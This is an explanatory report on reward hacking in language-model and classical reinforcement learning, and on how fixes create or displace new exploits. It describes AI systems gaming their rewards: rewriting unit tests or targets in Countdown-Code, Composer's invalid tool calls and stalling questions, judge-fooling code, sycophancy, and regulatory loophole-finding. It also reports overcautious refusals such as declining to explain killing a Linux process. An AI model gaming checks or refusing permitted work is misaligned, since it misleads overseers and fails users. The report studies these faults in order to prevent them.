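# How Fixes for Reward Hacking Create New Exploits in AI Training

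## How rewards are gamed and what a mitigation changes

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. AI companies use this method in the later stages of building a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. The score only approximates what the developers want, so training can raise it through behaviour that nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming. Developers respond with mitigations, which are changes to the reward, data, prompts or environment meant to stop a known case of it. But a mitigation also changes which behaviours score well, so it may cause a new fault.

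### One step of training

A training step starts from a prompt, such as a request for a short program. The model in training (the policy) writes one or more complete attempts (rollouts), and a scoring rule gives each one a number. The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely and rollouts like the low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score usually applies to a whole response rather than to individual words. A good score therefore reinforces everything in the rollout, including parts that did not contribute to the score.

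The score can come from people's preferences or from a mechanical check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Training then uses this model's score as the reward. This suits requests such as "explain opportunity cost", where clarity and helpfulness matter and no answer key exists. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring. Lambert gives the example of a function that should return Fibonacci numbers. Three unit tests check that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and the reward is 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise.

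Checks are harder to fool than reward models, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) notes that checks allow much longer training. But checks are also narrow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) points out that a check on the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

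Many developers update the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy generates several rollouts for each prompt, 64 in that work. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rollouts with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely. GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a frozen earlier model.

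Under GRPO, only a rollout's score relative to the others in its group matters. If four rollouts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their adjustments are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four score 1, every adjustment is 0, even if all four cheated.

### Proxy reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. Wang and colleagues write *r*\*(*x*, *y*) for the true value of an output *y* to a prompt *x*, and *r̃*(*x*, *y*) for the proxy. The difference between them is the proxy gap. Reward hacking happens when training shifts the policy toward outputs that raise *r̃* while lowering *r*\*. Usually nobody can compute *r*\*, which makes hacking hard to measure.

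*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the proxy reward and the true reward can both be measured exactly. The policy must combine a given set of numbers, using each once, into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It works on two files, one containing the problem and a blank for the answer, and the other containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the answer solves the problem as originally set. A rollout counts as reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

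The policy can easily cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it knows how to reach. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating in about 60% of its attempts, always by changing the target. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not cheat when trained this way. Khalifa and colleagues also tried having it first imitate some 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, it cheated in 96% of its attempts, almost always by rewriting the test. This doesn't require a hidden motive in the model, because training reinforces whatever earns reward, including cheating.

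### Where a mitigation can act

A mitigation can act on the reward, the data, the prompt or the environment, and *Countdown-Code* offers an example of each.

Khalifa and colleagues changed the reward itself, subtracting a fixed penalty from any rollout that passed the test without solving the problem. Cheating fell and honest performance kept improving. Baldo and colleagues automate such penalties for reward models. A language model periodically reads the rollouts and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and a judging model applies them to every rollout. *IR³* (2026) instead splits a learned reward into an estimated clean part and an estimated hacking part. Developers can then train on the clean part alone, subtract the hacking part, or cap it.

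Khalifa and colleagues deleted the cheating examples from the training data before the imitation stage. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the best result of any condition. Prompt instructions that forbade tampering with the tests suppressed cheating faster than the penalties did, so both the stricter and milder wordings would look successful if judged only by the cheating rate. But the true reward fell to zero with the stricter wording and was near 40% with the milder one.

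The obvious environment fix is to make the test file read-only. As a rule of thumb, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Finds A Way* that developers revise the reward if the scoring rule itself favours the wrong behaviour, and repair the environment if the rule is reasonable but a bug or omission lets the system bypass the task. They add that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and environment jointly define the task.

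### Four outcomes and a test to separate them

The outcomes of a mitigation fall into four categories, which are specific to this report rather than standard. Wang and colleagues instead classify reward hacking by whether it exploits surface features of the text, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the surrounding environment. Their classification identifies the weakness but doesn't show whether the mitigation had anything to do with it.

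A *created exploit* is a new unwanted behaviour that earns reward because of a term the mitigation adds to the reward. A *displaced exploit* already earned reward under the original setup, and becomes the best option once a higher-reward behaviour is blocked. Suppose *Countdown-Code* locked the test file but left the target editable. A policy that used to rewrite the test could now change the target instead, which would have earned the same reward all along. AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Spillover* is a correction that spreads to cases it was not meant for, although it earns no reward there. A mitigation may also *merely fail*, in which case the old exploit continues.

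The test is to score the new behaviour and the answer the developers wanted on the same prompt, first with the original reward alone and then with the mitigation's term alone. A reward "favours" a behaviour if it scores that behaviour above the wanted answer.

If the behaviour raises only the mitigation's reward term, the exploit is created. If it raises only the original reward, the exploit is displaced. If it raises neither and was absent before the mitigation, it is probably spillover. If it raises both, the fault is a mixture and needs two repairs. A failed mitigation is easier to recognise, because the behaviour is the old one and still gets a higher total reward than the wanted answer.

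Some mitigations have no separate term. When developers retrain a reward model on new comparisons, for example, the term is the new score minus the old score for the same rollout. If a mitigation changes the prompt or data but not the scoring, its term is zero, so it cannot create an exploit in this sense, though it can displace one or spill over.

The order in which exploits appear is a poor substitute for the test. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment with the video game StarCraft II in which researchers rewarded software agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some shields regenerate, so the agents learned to let them recover and damage them again, over and over. After the researchers patched this, the agents found a way to break the simulator. That sequence alone does not show whether the patch made breaking the simulator rewarding or whether it had always been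 rewarding but earned less reward than farming the shields.

### A worked example

Suppose a library trains a model to answer history questions and name a source. The reward model gives higher scores to answers that look well sourced, and the policy has learned to make sources up. An honest answer that cites one relevant book scores 6, and one that cites a made-up book scores 9. (These numbers are invented.)

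The library adds a checker that looks up each title in a catalogue. It adds 1 point for every book it finds and deducts 5 for every book it doesn't. The honest answer now scores 7 and the one with the imaginary book scores 4, so the model no longer gains by using the known exploit. The table shows what might happen next in four separate training runs.

| Behaviour | Original reward | Mitigation's term | Total | Wanted answer's total | Outcome |
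|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists six real books on unrelated subjects | 4 | +6 | 10 | 7 | Created exploit |
| Cites a real book that does not support the claim | 8 | +1 | 9 | 7 | Displaced exploit |
| Declines to make up book titles for a novelist | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 | Spillover |
| Still invents a source, because the library set the deduction at 1 instead of 5 | 9 | −1 | 8 | 7 | Mitigation fails |

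The padded list scores 4 on the original reward, compared with 6 for the honest answer, and wins only because the checker adds a bonus for each book. The unsupported citation gets the same one-point bonus as the honest answer, so the checker gives it no advantage. It already scored higher on the original reward, 8 to 6, but the policy had little reason to produce it while imaginary books scored 9.

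The wanted answer to the novelist's request does invent titles, and the library has switched the checker off for fiction. The original reward gives the wanted answer 7 and the refusal 3, and the checker adds 0 to both. The policy still refuses, because a habit it learned on history questions has carried over. If the checker had been left on, it would have deducted 5 points for one invented title, leaving the wanted answer at 2, below the refusal's 3. The same refusal would then be a created exploit. Only the scores distinguish the two cases, because the transcript would look the same in both.

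### Why the difference matters

When a mitigation creates an exploit, the mitigation needs to be changed. If the library caps the bonus at one point per answer, the padded list's score drops from 10 to 5 and the honest answer scores highest again.

That cap leaves the unsupported citation's total at 9. Removing the checker wouldn't help either, because the original reward gives the bad citation a higher score even without it. Fixing a displaced exploit requires changing the original reward. Here the library would have to retrain its reward model on examples in which the cited book doesn't support the claim. If the score for such answers fell from 8 to 4, their total would be 5.

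In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to seek good outcomes under 72 simulated sets of regulations. Each time the model found a loophole, they patched it by adding a rule, and any later rollout that broke the rule earned no reward. The simulator that scored outcomes never changed, so a loophole found after the fifth patch would have had the same outcome score before the first. Such a loophole counts as displaced under the test above. The patches often closed shallow exploits but left the underlying mechanism intact, and the model moved on to subtler loopholes.

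When a mitigation merely fails, it may only need to be stronger, though the reason for the failure is worth working out. In *Countdown-Code* the penalties were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a cheating rollout still received at least 0.25, while an honest failure received 0. On a problem that no rollout solves, cheating therefore still gets the highest reward. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. One cheating rollout at 0.25 among three failures at 0 gets the same boost as it would at 1. A larger penalty helps when some rollouts solve the problem honestly, but when none do, only a penalty of the full 1 removes the incentive to cheat.

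Spillover calls for different training data. The library's original reward already ranks the answer the novelist wanted above the refusal, so the reward doesn't need repair. The refusal persists because training rarely includes prompts like the novelist's, and the fix is to add more of them. The collapse under strict prompting in *Countdown-Code* may also be spillover, because the instruction added no reward of its own and the original reward still gave 1 for a solved problem and 0 for a failed one. In 2023, some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. If no reward encouraged that refusal, it was spillover, and according to Lambert the accepted remedy is to modify the training data.

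## Why blocking one exploit often leads to a similar one

The phrase "nearest unblocked strategy" comes from a page of the same name on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Its author is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Suppose an AI ranks some plan *X* highest, and its developers add a penalty that they think covers everything bad about *X*. Yudkowsky argues that the AI's next choice may well be the plan most similar to *X* that escapes the penalty, so he expects patching to routinely produce displaced exploits.

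### The argument

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish, so the programmers make it more capable. It can now think of giving people heroin, and it starts planning to do so. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any outcome in which the AI administers heroin. The AI switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it sets out to research a new one. They add a broader penalty for forcibly drugging people, and the AI builds a separate machine to do it, then pays humans to do it, then plans an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit its goal, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

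In the page's notation, *U*₁ is the AI's original goal and *X*₁ is the best plan it can find under that goal. The programmers dislike *X*₁, so they add a penalty term *P*₁, making the new goal *U*₂ = *U*₁ + *P*₁. For a while, the best available plan is acceptable. Then the AI gains more options, and the best plan under *U*₂ becomes *X*₂, which differs from *X*₁ just enough to avoid *P*₁, so the programmers need a second penalty, *P*₂. A penalty can therefore look successful only because the AI can't yet find a way around it.

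The argument assumes that the AI searches for whatever serves its goal, so if developers block one route to a result, it can take another. It also assumes that the range of options is too rich for anyone to list everything that resembles the blocked one. Nobody can list every chemical that acts like heroin, for example, whereas someone who forbids the centre square in tic-tac-toe can check the other eight and confirm that none is strategically almost the same.

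Finally, the developers must lack an exact specification of what they value. Chess is also very rich, but a chess program has an exact test for a won game, so its programmers don't have to keep patching its definition of a good position. Yudkowsky compares the instruction "Do this, but not in some weird worthless way" to the word "poisonous", which seems simple to a human but describes a very complicated set of molecules. A few labelled examples are unlikely to define such a set.

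He also points to people and companies that expect no punishment if they follow the letter of the law but not its spirit. When lawmakers ban a profitable scheme, those people and companies usually switch to a similar one that barely complies.

Language-model training often meets all three conditions. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found two similar exploits while training its Composer model. Its training process originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which weren't penalised. Cursor doesn't say that the first fix led to the second exploit.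 If the fix did lead to it, the questions were a displaced exploit, since they would have avoided the negative reward under the original scoring too.

### How many penalties it takes

Suppose the intended behaviour scores 6, exploit A scores 10 and exploit B scores 9.5. Training settles on A, so the developers see A and subtract 5 from its score. A now scores 5, and training moves to B, which nobody has seen yet. Subtracting 5 from B as well lowers it to 4.5, but if there is also an exploit C that scores 7, training moves to C instead of the intended behaviour.

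| Behaviour | Original reward | After a penalty of 5 on A | After penalties of 5 on A and B | With a bonus of 4.5 for the intended behaviour instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Exploit A | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Exploit B | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Exploit C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

*R*(*x*) is the original reward of a behaviour *x*, and *w* is the intended behaviour. An exploit *x* that scores above *w* needs a penalty larger than *R*(*x*) − *R*(*w*) to fall below it. That means more than 4 for A, more than 3.5 for B and more than 1 for C. If each penalty covers a single behaviour, the number of penalties needed is the number of exploits that score above *w*, which here is three. A harsher penalty on A doesn't reduce that number, because taking 50 points off A still leaves B at 9.5.

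A broader penalty can reduce the number of rules needed. One rule against tampering with tests might cover both A and B. The developers then need the smallest set of rules that covers every exploit that scores above 6 without also penalizing the intended behaviour. They can't work out in advance how many rules that will take, because they don't know all the exploits.

Even a single task can have several exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a task in which an AI agent must set up a virtual display on a server. Agents found three ways to pass the check without doing the work: faking the software packages, the running process or the program that reports the display's settings. A defence against one may leave the other two open. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) likewise judges that one round of patching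 is not enough, and alternates automated attacks with repairs.

The last column of the table shows a different approach. A bonus of 4.5 for the intended behaviour puts it ahead of A, B, C and every undiscovered exploit that scores below 10.5. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so adding 4.5 to the intended rollouts has the same effect as subtracting 4.5 from everything the developers haven't approved. Arbital similarly recommends keeping an AI within a conservative set of permitted strategies instead of allowing everything except a list of banned ones.

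This is difficult because the developers need a way to recognise the intended behaviour. If the check that awards the bonus also accepts B, then B rises to 14 and still outscores the intended behaviour by 3.5. If the check misses some good answers, they stay at 6, and an unwanted behaviour that used to score 2 can score higher by receiving the bonus, which would be a created exploit. A developer with a perfect check could use it as the reward and would not need bonuses or penalties.

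### Whether AI systems search this way

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, objected in the comments on the Arbital page. He found the reasoning sensible, but read it as a case against one way of building AI, in which a system maximises an explicit goal and ad hoc penalties rule out bad solutions. That approach seemed to him "totally doomed" for many reasons, so he thought it unlikely that anyone would build such a system. He argued that developers who can't explicitly define what they want need a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. He wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed.

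Yudkowsky replied that the disagreement might be over whether advanced AI systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Christiano had proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action a human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that these too would end up maximising something once somebody worked out the design in more detail.

Later practice partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. As Christiano expected, a reward model learned from people's judgements is not an explicit definition of good behaviour. But developers do add ad hoc penalties to both reward models and mechanical checks. Training also favours whatever scores well, whether people wrote the reward or a model learned it, so Yudkowsky's first condition holds for the training process even if the finished model isn't maximising anything.

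But training is a less thorough search than the one in the happiness example, where the AI picks the best of all the plans it can conceive. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the rollouts. If the policy produces exploit B once in 10,000 attempts, and training draws 64 rollouts for each prompt, B will appear about once every 156 prompts. After the developers block A, the policy might settle on the intended behaviour for some time, even though B would score higher. The exploit that replaces A is likely to be one the policy already produces fairly often.

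Some exploits are therefore much more important to block than others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted one wrong answer on every problem, and each problem also had its own wrong answer that the checker accepted only there. They then compared two patches that removed the same number of errors from the checker. One made it reject the universal wrong answer, and the other made it reject all the single-problem ones.

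After further training, the model with the first patch was right 98.7% of the time, and the model with the second was right 90.9% of the time. With larger training steps, the gap between them averaged 38 points. The checker's own score stayed at 97.3% or above in every condition, so developers who watched only that score would have seen nothing wrong.

Part of the gap arises because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding the universal answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, where it also earns reward. A wrong answer that works on only one problem becomes less likely as the model trains on the problems where it fails. But when Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with separate parameters for each problem, a gap of 6 points remained, which they attribute to the starting model giving the two kinds of wrong answer different probabilities. If the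 two effects add up, shared parameters account for about 32 of the 38 points with larger training steps. With smaller steps, they account for only about 2 of the 8 points, and those 2 points could be due to chance. The experiment is tiny and the researchers planted the wrong answers, so it shows that the choice of patch can matter this much, but not how much it matters in a large language model.

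### Learning what a patch is for

If developers can't list every bad behaviour, perhaps the AI can infer the rest from a few examples. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) proposes that an AI should treat the instruction "avoid *X*" as evidence about what its developers care about. Image classifiers already generalise this way. After training on some photographs of dogs, they can recognise dogs in new photographs.

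His example is a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point for every turn it takes. The shortest route runs over a baby. If the developers add a 100-point penalty for hitting the baby, the robot steers around it and crushes some vases, which they also valued. Armstrong would instead have the robot estimate from labelled examples that people care about roughly one object in six, and that each of those is worth 10 points. Crushing an unknown object then loses the robot about 1.7 points on average. The best route takes nine turns and crosses two objects, for an expected total of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

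People may also underestimate how many things they care about. Suppose they first say they care about one object in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, and stop there, though the true figure is one in three. A robot that has seen them keep raising the estimate can extrapolate and use one in three straight away. The expected loss from crushing an object then rises from 0.8 points to 3.3, so the robot will go three turns out of its way to spare an unknown object, when before it would not have gone one.

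In the comments, Wei Dai asked how the AI could discover a mistake that people had not allowed for, such as being completely certain that something terrible was harmless. Dai also pointed out that Armstrong's AI never fully settles what people value, and might use enormous resources pursuing a blurred version of it. People could prevent that by shutting the AI down, but safety would then depend mostly on their ability to do so. Armstrong answered that a blurred goal may be acceptable if it keeps the AI from maximising the wrong one. He agreed that the last part of his proposal was underdeveloped.

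*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tests a related method, which learns a correction to add to a flawed reward. The method trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, updates the correction, and repeats. When the flawed reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction could raise the score of the better behaviour or lower the score of the worse one. The method favours lowering, on the assumption that most flawed rewards score bad behaviour too highly. It also discourages changes wherever the original reward already ranks a pair correctly.

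They tried this in four simulators, covering pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid in which an agent waters tomatoes. In the traffic task, the flawed reward was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp so that nobody could merge. After the first round of preferences, no competing method outperformed theirs in any of the four. But a learned correction can be exploited too. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained for longer on the repaired rewards, performance stayed steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. They also generated the preferences from the true reward with random noise, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work with the overconfident people who worried Armstrong.

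In language models, even simple penalties sometimes generalise. Khalifa and colleagues penalised cheating only on their number puzzles and tested the model on ordinary programming tasks. As they increased the penalty, cheating fell from 38% to 15% on one set of tasks and from 14% to 3% on another. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to put increasingly complicated code into its actions, which led the language model judging them to approve wrong answers. The developers then applied a single style check to every task, which prevented further reward hacking in their follow-up experiments.

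How far a patch generalises seems to depend on how similar the exploits are. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained detectors on one kind of reward hacking and tested them on others. A detector's score was the probability that it rated a hacked output as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors scored 0.75 to 0.77 when trained on sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and tested on answer padding, or the reverse. They scored only 0.55 to 0.62 when either trained or tested on gaming code tests.

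A model trained to game code tests also became more sycophantic. Its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it received no reward for sycophancy. A patch learned from examples of one exploit may therefore miss other exploits that the original training made more common.

### Banning loopholes in simulated regulations

SocioHack, a loophole experiment by Liu and colleagues, is the most direct test of repeated patching. It uses 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 come from real regulations whose loopholes were later closed by amendments. The researchers removed the amendments to see whether a model would find the same loopholes again. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 contain the same planted loopholes but are set in invented worlds.

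The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the regulation, the scoring criteria and all the bans so far, and writes a plan in ordinary prose. Its prompt doesn't include instructions to look for loopholes. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, translates the plan into actions, works out their consequences under fixed rules and adds up the points. The policy writes six plans per round. After each round, Gemini-3-flash writes bans on the loopholes that succeeded, and the next round's prompt includes them. A valid plan that breaks no ban gets between 0 and 1 for its rank in the group, plus 1 if it beats the best score so far or 0.5 if it doesn't.

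After ten rounds, Liu and colleagues measured the share of known loopholes that the policy had found. For the historical regulations, this was the share of real amendments that matched at least one of its plans. They compared reinforcement learning with three methods that had the same budget of 60 plans but left the model's parameters unchanged. In repeated prompting, the model was given the same kind of growing ban list. In one-pass sampling, it wrote all 60 plans at once with no bans. In evolutionary search, a language model combined and altered the better plans.

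| Method | Historical regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with bans | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Repeated prompting with bans | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| One-pass sampling, no bans | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

On the historical regulations, reinforcement learning found 61.25% of the loopholes, while repeated prompting with bans but no training found 42.81%. Bans alone were not enough to keep the model finding new loopholes, and updating its parameters made a large difference. But one-pass sampling, with neither bans nor training, found 53.75%, so reinforcement learning beat the untrained model's best result by only 7.5 points. Reinforcement learning did not lead on the other two sets. Liu and colleagues suggest that the systems in those sets contain little beyond the planted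 loophole, while real regulations have many weaknesses that interact. This fits Yudkowsky's second condition, because a ban is less likely to lead to a neighbouring exploit when few exist.

The historical loopholes are also public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them before the experiment. Four other models given the same training found between 46% and 52% of the loopholes.

Stronger penalties made little difference. Each scoring system already deducted points for bad outcomes, such as the suspension of an account, and Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by factors from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of loopholes found stayed roughly flat, and the model still found most of them at 20 times the original deduction. The worked example suggests that this is because a loophole that avoids the penalised outcome loses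 no points, however large the deduction.

The researchers also tried changing the training method on three of the historical regulations, where the policy found 70% of the loopholes on average under ordinary training. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the policy's plans less varied, reduced this figure the most, but only to 57%. With a KL penalty, it stayed between 67% and 73% at every strength they tried. Encouraging more varied output gave 63% to 73%, and periodically resetting the trained parameters gave 67%. With three regulations, a single loophole could account for a three-point difference, so these results aren't precise enough to rank the weaker defences.

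Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments, and the model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each. Scores mostly peaked early and then declined, and no plan passed in the final round in four of the five environments. So the bans eventually reduced what the model could gain. Even then, many low-scoring plans echoed the wording of the bans while keeping the mechanism the bans were supposed to stop. According to Liu and colleagues, many bans described the visible form of an exploit and missed the mechanism behind it. This is partly a weakness of the model that wrote the bans, and a more careful writer might have needed fewer of them.

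The study depends heavily on Gemini-3-flash, which simulated the outcomes, wrote the bans and judged whether a plan matched a real amendment. Its judgments agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 sampled matches, and annotators rated its translation of plans into actions as reasonable 89.8% of the time. The policy correctly predicted which of two plans the simulator would score higher only 53.7% of the time, so it probably wasn't just learning the simulator's quirks. Liu and colleagues still caution that the simulator simplifies how institutions work, and that the judge may give too much credit to broad strategies or miss legal subtleties. They also note that their results describe a mechanism and don't measure real economic damage.

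The late loopholes in SocioHack are displaced exploits by the sorting test, because the scoring of outcomes never changed. This is an inference from how the reward works, since Liu and colleagues did not score an honest plan alongside each loophole. The exception would be a ban so badly worded that it also prohibited the honest plan. A loophole that scored below the honest plan before such a ban and above it afterwards would be a created exploit.

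## Shaping bonuses and side-effect penalties in classical reinforcement learning

The bans in SocioHack mostly led to displaced exploits. Clear cases of created exploits come from older research, in which a small program (the agent) learned to steer a simulated vehicle or cross a grid. The researchers wrote the original reward and the added term as separate formulas, so readers can work out which one favoured the unwanted behaviour.

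### Bonuses for progress

Many tasks give a reward only at the end. An agent that begins with random actions may almost never get that far, so it has little to learn from. Reward shaping adds rewards for signs of progress along the way.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a bonus for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away from it. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It collected the bonus for about half of each lap, while approaching the goal, and lost nothing for the rest. The bonus created this exploit, since circling would have earned nothing if the agent had been rewarded only for reaching the goal.

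Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show the same fault on a straight road with four positions and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent loses 1 point for each step between positions and earns 100 for the step from the fourth position to the goal. If the designers add 3 points for each step to the right except the one into the goal, each of those steps earns 2 points, while a step to the left still loses 1. The agent can then go from the first position to the fourth and back for a gain of 3 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 3 points, and it can repeat this lap indefinitely.

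### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of bonus avoids this problem in every task. The designers give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from *s* to *s*′ then earns a bonus of

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies future reward for each step of delay. Whatever potentials the designers choose, the best policies with the bonus are exactly the best policies without it.

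Klassen's example has no discounting, so γ is 1. The four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A step to the right still earns 3 extra points, but a step to the left now loses 3.

| Route from the first position | Original reward | With 3 points per step right | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One lap, then the goal | 91 | 109 | 100 |
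| Ten laps, then the goal | 37 | 136 | 46 |

With the simple bonus, every extra lap increases the total reward. The potential-based bonus adds 9 points to every route, no matter how many laps it includes, so the direct route remains the best.

The reason is that the terms cancel in pairs. Along a route through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second adds γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁), which the agent multiplies by γ because it comes one step later. The first step's +γΦ(*s*₁) therefore meets a −γΦ(*s*₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. That depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. (Klassen's goal has a potential of 9 instead, but without discounting this only shifts every route's total by the same amount.)

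The γ in the formula is easy to overlook, but omitting it lets the agent gain reward from a pointless round trip. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the bonus is just the rise in potential. A step from potential 0 to potential 3 earns 3 points, and the step back loses 3, which discounting reduces to 2.7, so the agent gains 0.3. Under the correct formula, the step out earns 2.7 and the step back still loses 2.7 after discounting, so the gain is zero.

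Klassen also gives the proof in terms of action values. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as well as possible. The bonus lowers the value of every action in state *s* by the same Φ(*s*), so the best action stays the best. The same subtraction applies to any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

The only other change to the reward that carries this guarantee for every task is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping failures to bonuses of other forms. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. On Klassen's road, the agent loses 2 points in total for a step right and a step back before any bonus, so a bonus of less than 2 for each step right would never make circling worthwhile.

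A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still earn from each state. For example, on a grid where each step loses the agent 1 point and a move succeeds 80% of the time, Klassen sets the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with such a bonus makes the same updates as an agent without the bonus whose initial action-value estimates include the potential. The bonus therefore works like an initial guess, which experience can correct.

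### Why the theorem doesn't protect mitigations

The theorem preserves the best policy for the designers' existing reward, even if that reward is wrong. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that minimises visible clutter, and so may hide things in the wrong cabinets or under tables. A potential-based bonus for carrying objects towards the right cabinet might speed up learning, but hiding objects would remain as good a solution as before.

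A mitigation is usually meant to change which behaviour scores highest, and a potential-based term can't do that. In the library example, an answer with an invented book scored 9 and an honest answer scored 6. Suppose the library assigns a potential of −5 to any draft that contains an invented title. Writing the title then loses 5 points, but finishing the answer moves the model to a final state with a potential of 0. This returns the 5 points, so the answer with the invented book still scores 9.

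Under GRPO, such a term has no effect when each rollout receives a single total score. Every rollout in a group starts from the same prompt, so the term adds the same amount to each and their relative scores don't change. Any penalty that makes an exploit score below the intended behaviour must therefore be a different kind of term, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it won't create a new exploit.

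### Penalties for side effects

Penalties for side effects show how this can happen. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path. Researchers have tried a general penalty for changing the environment, so that designers don't have to list every object the robot should leave alone.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the agent's reward at each step as *r* − β*d*(*s*; *s*′). The task reward is *r*, *d* measures how far the actual state *s* deviates from a baseline state *s*′, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around a vase when breaking it would save only a little time, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

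An obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, and the agent receives a penalty for that. It therefore learns to knock the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

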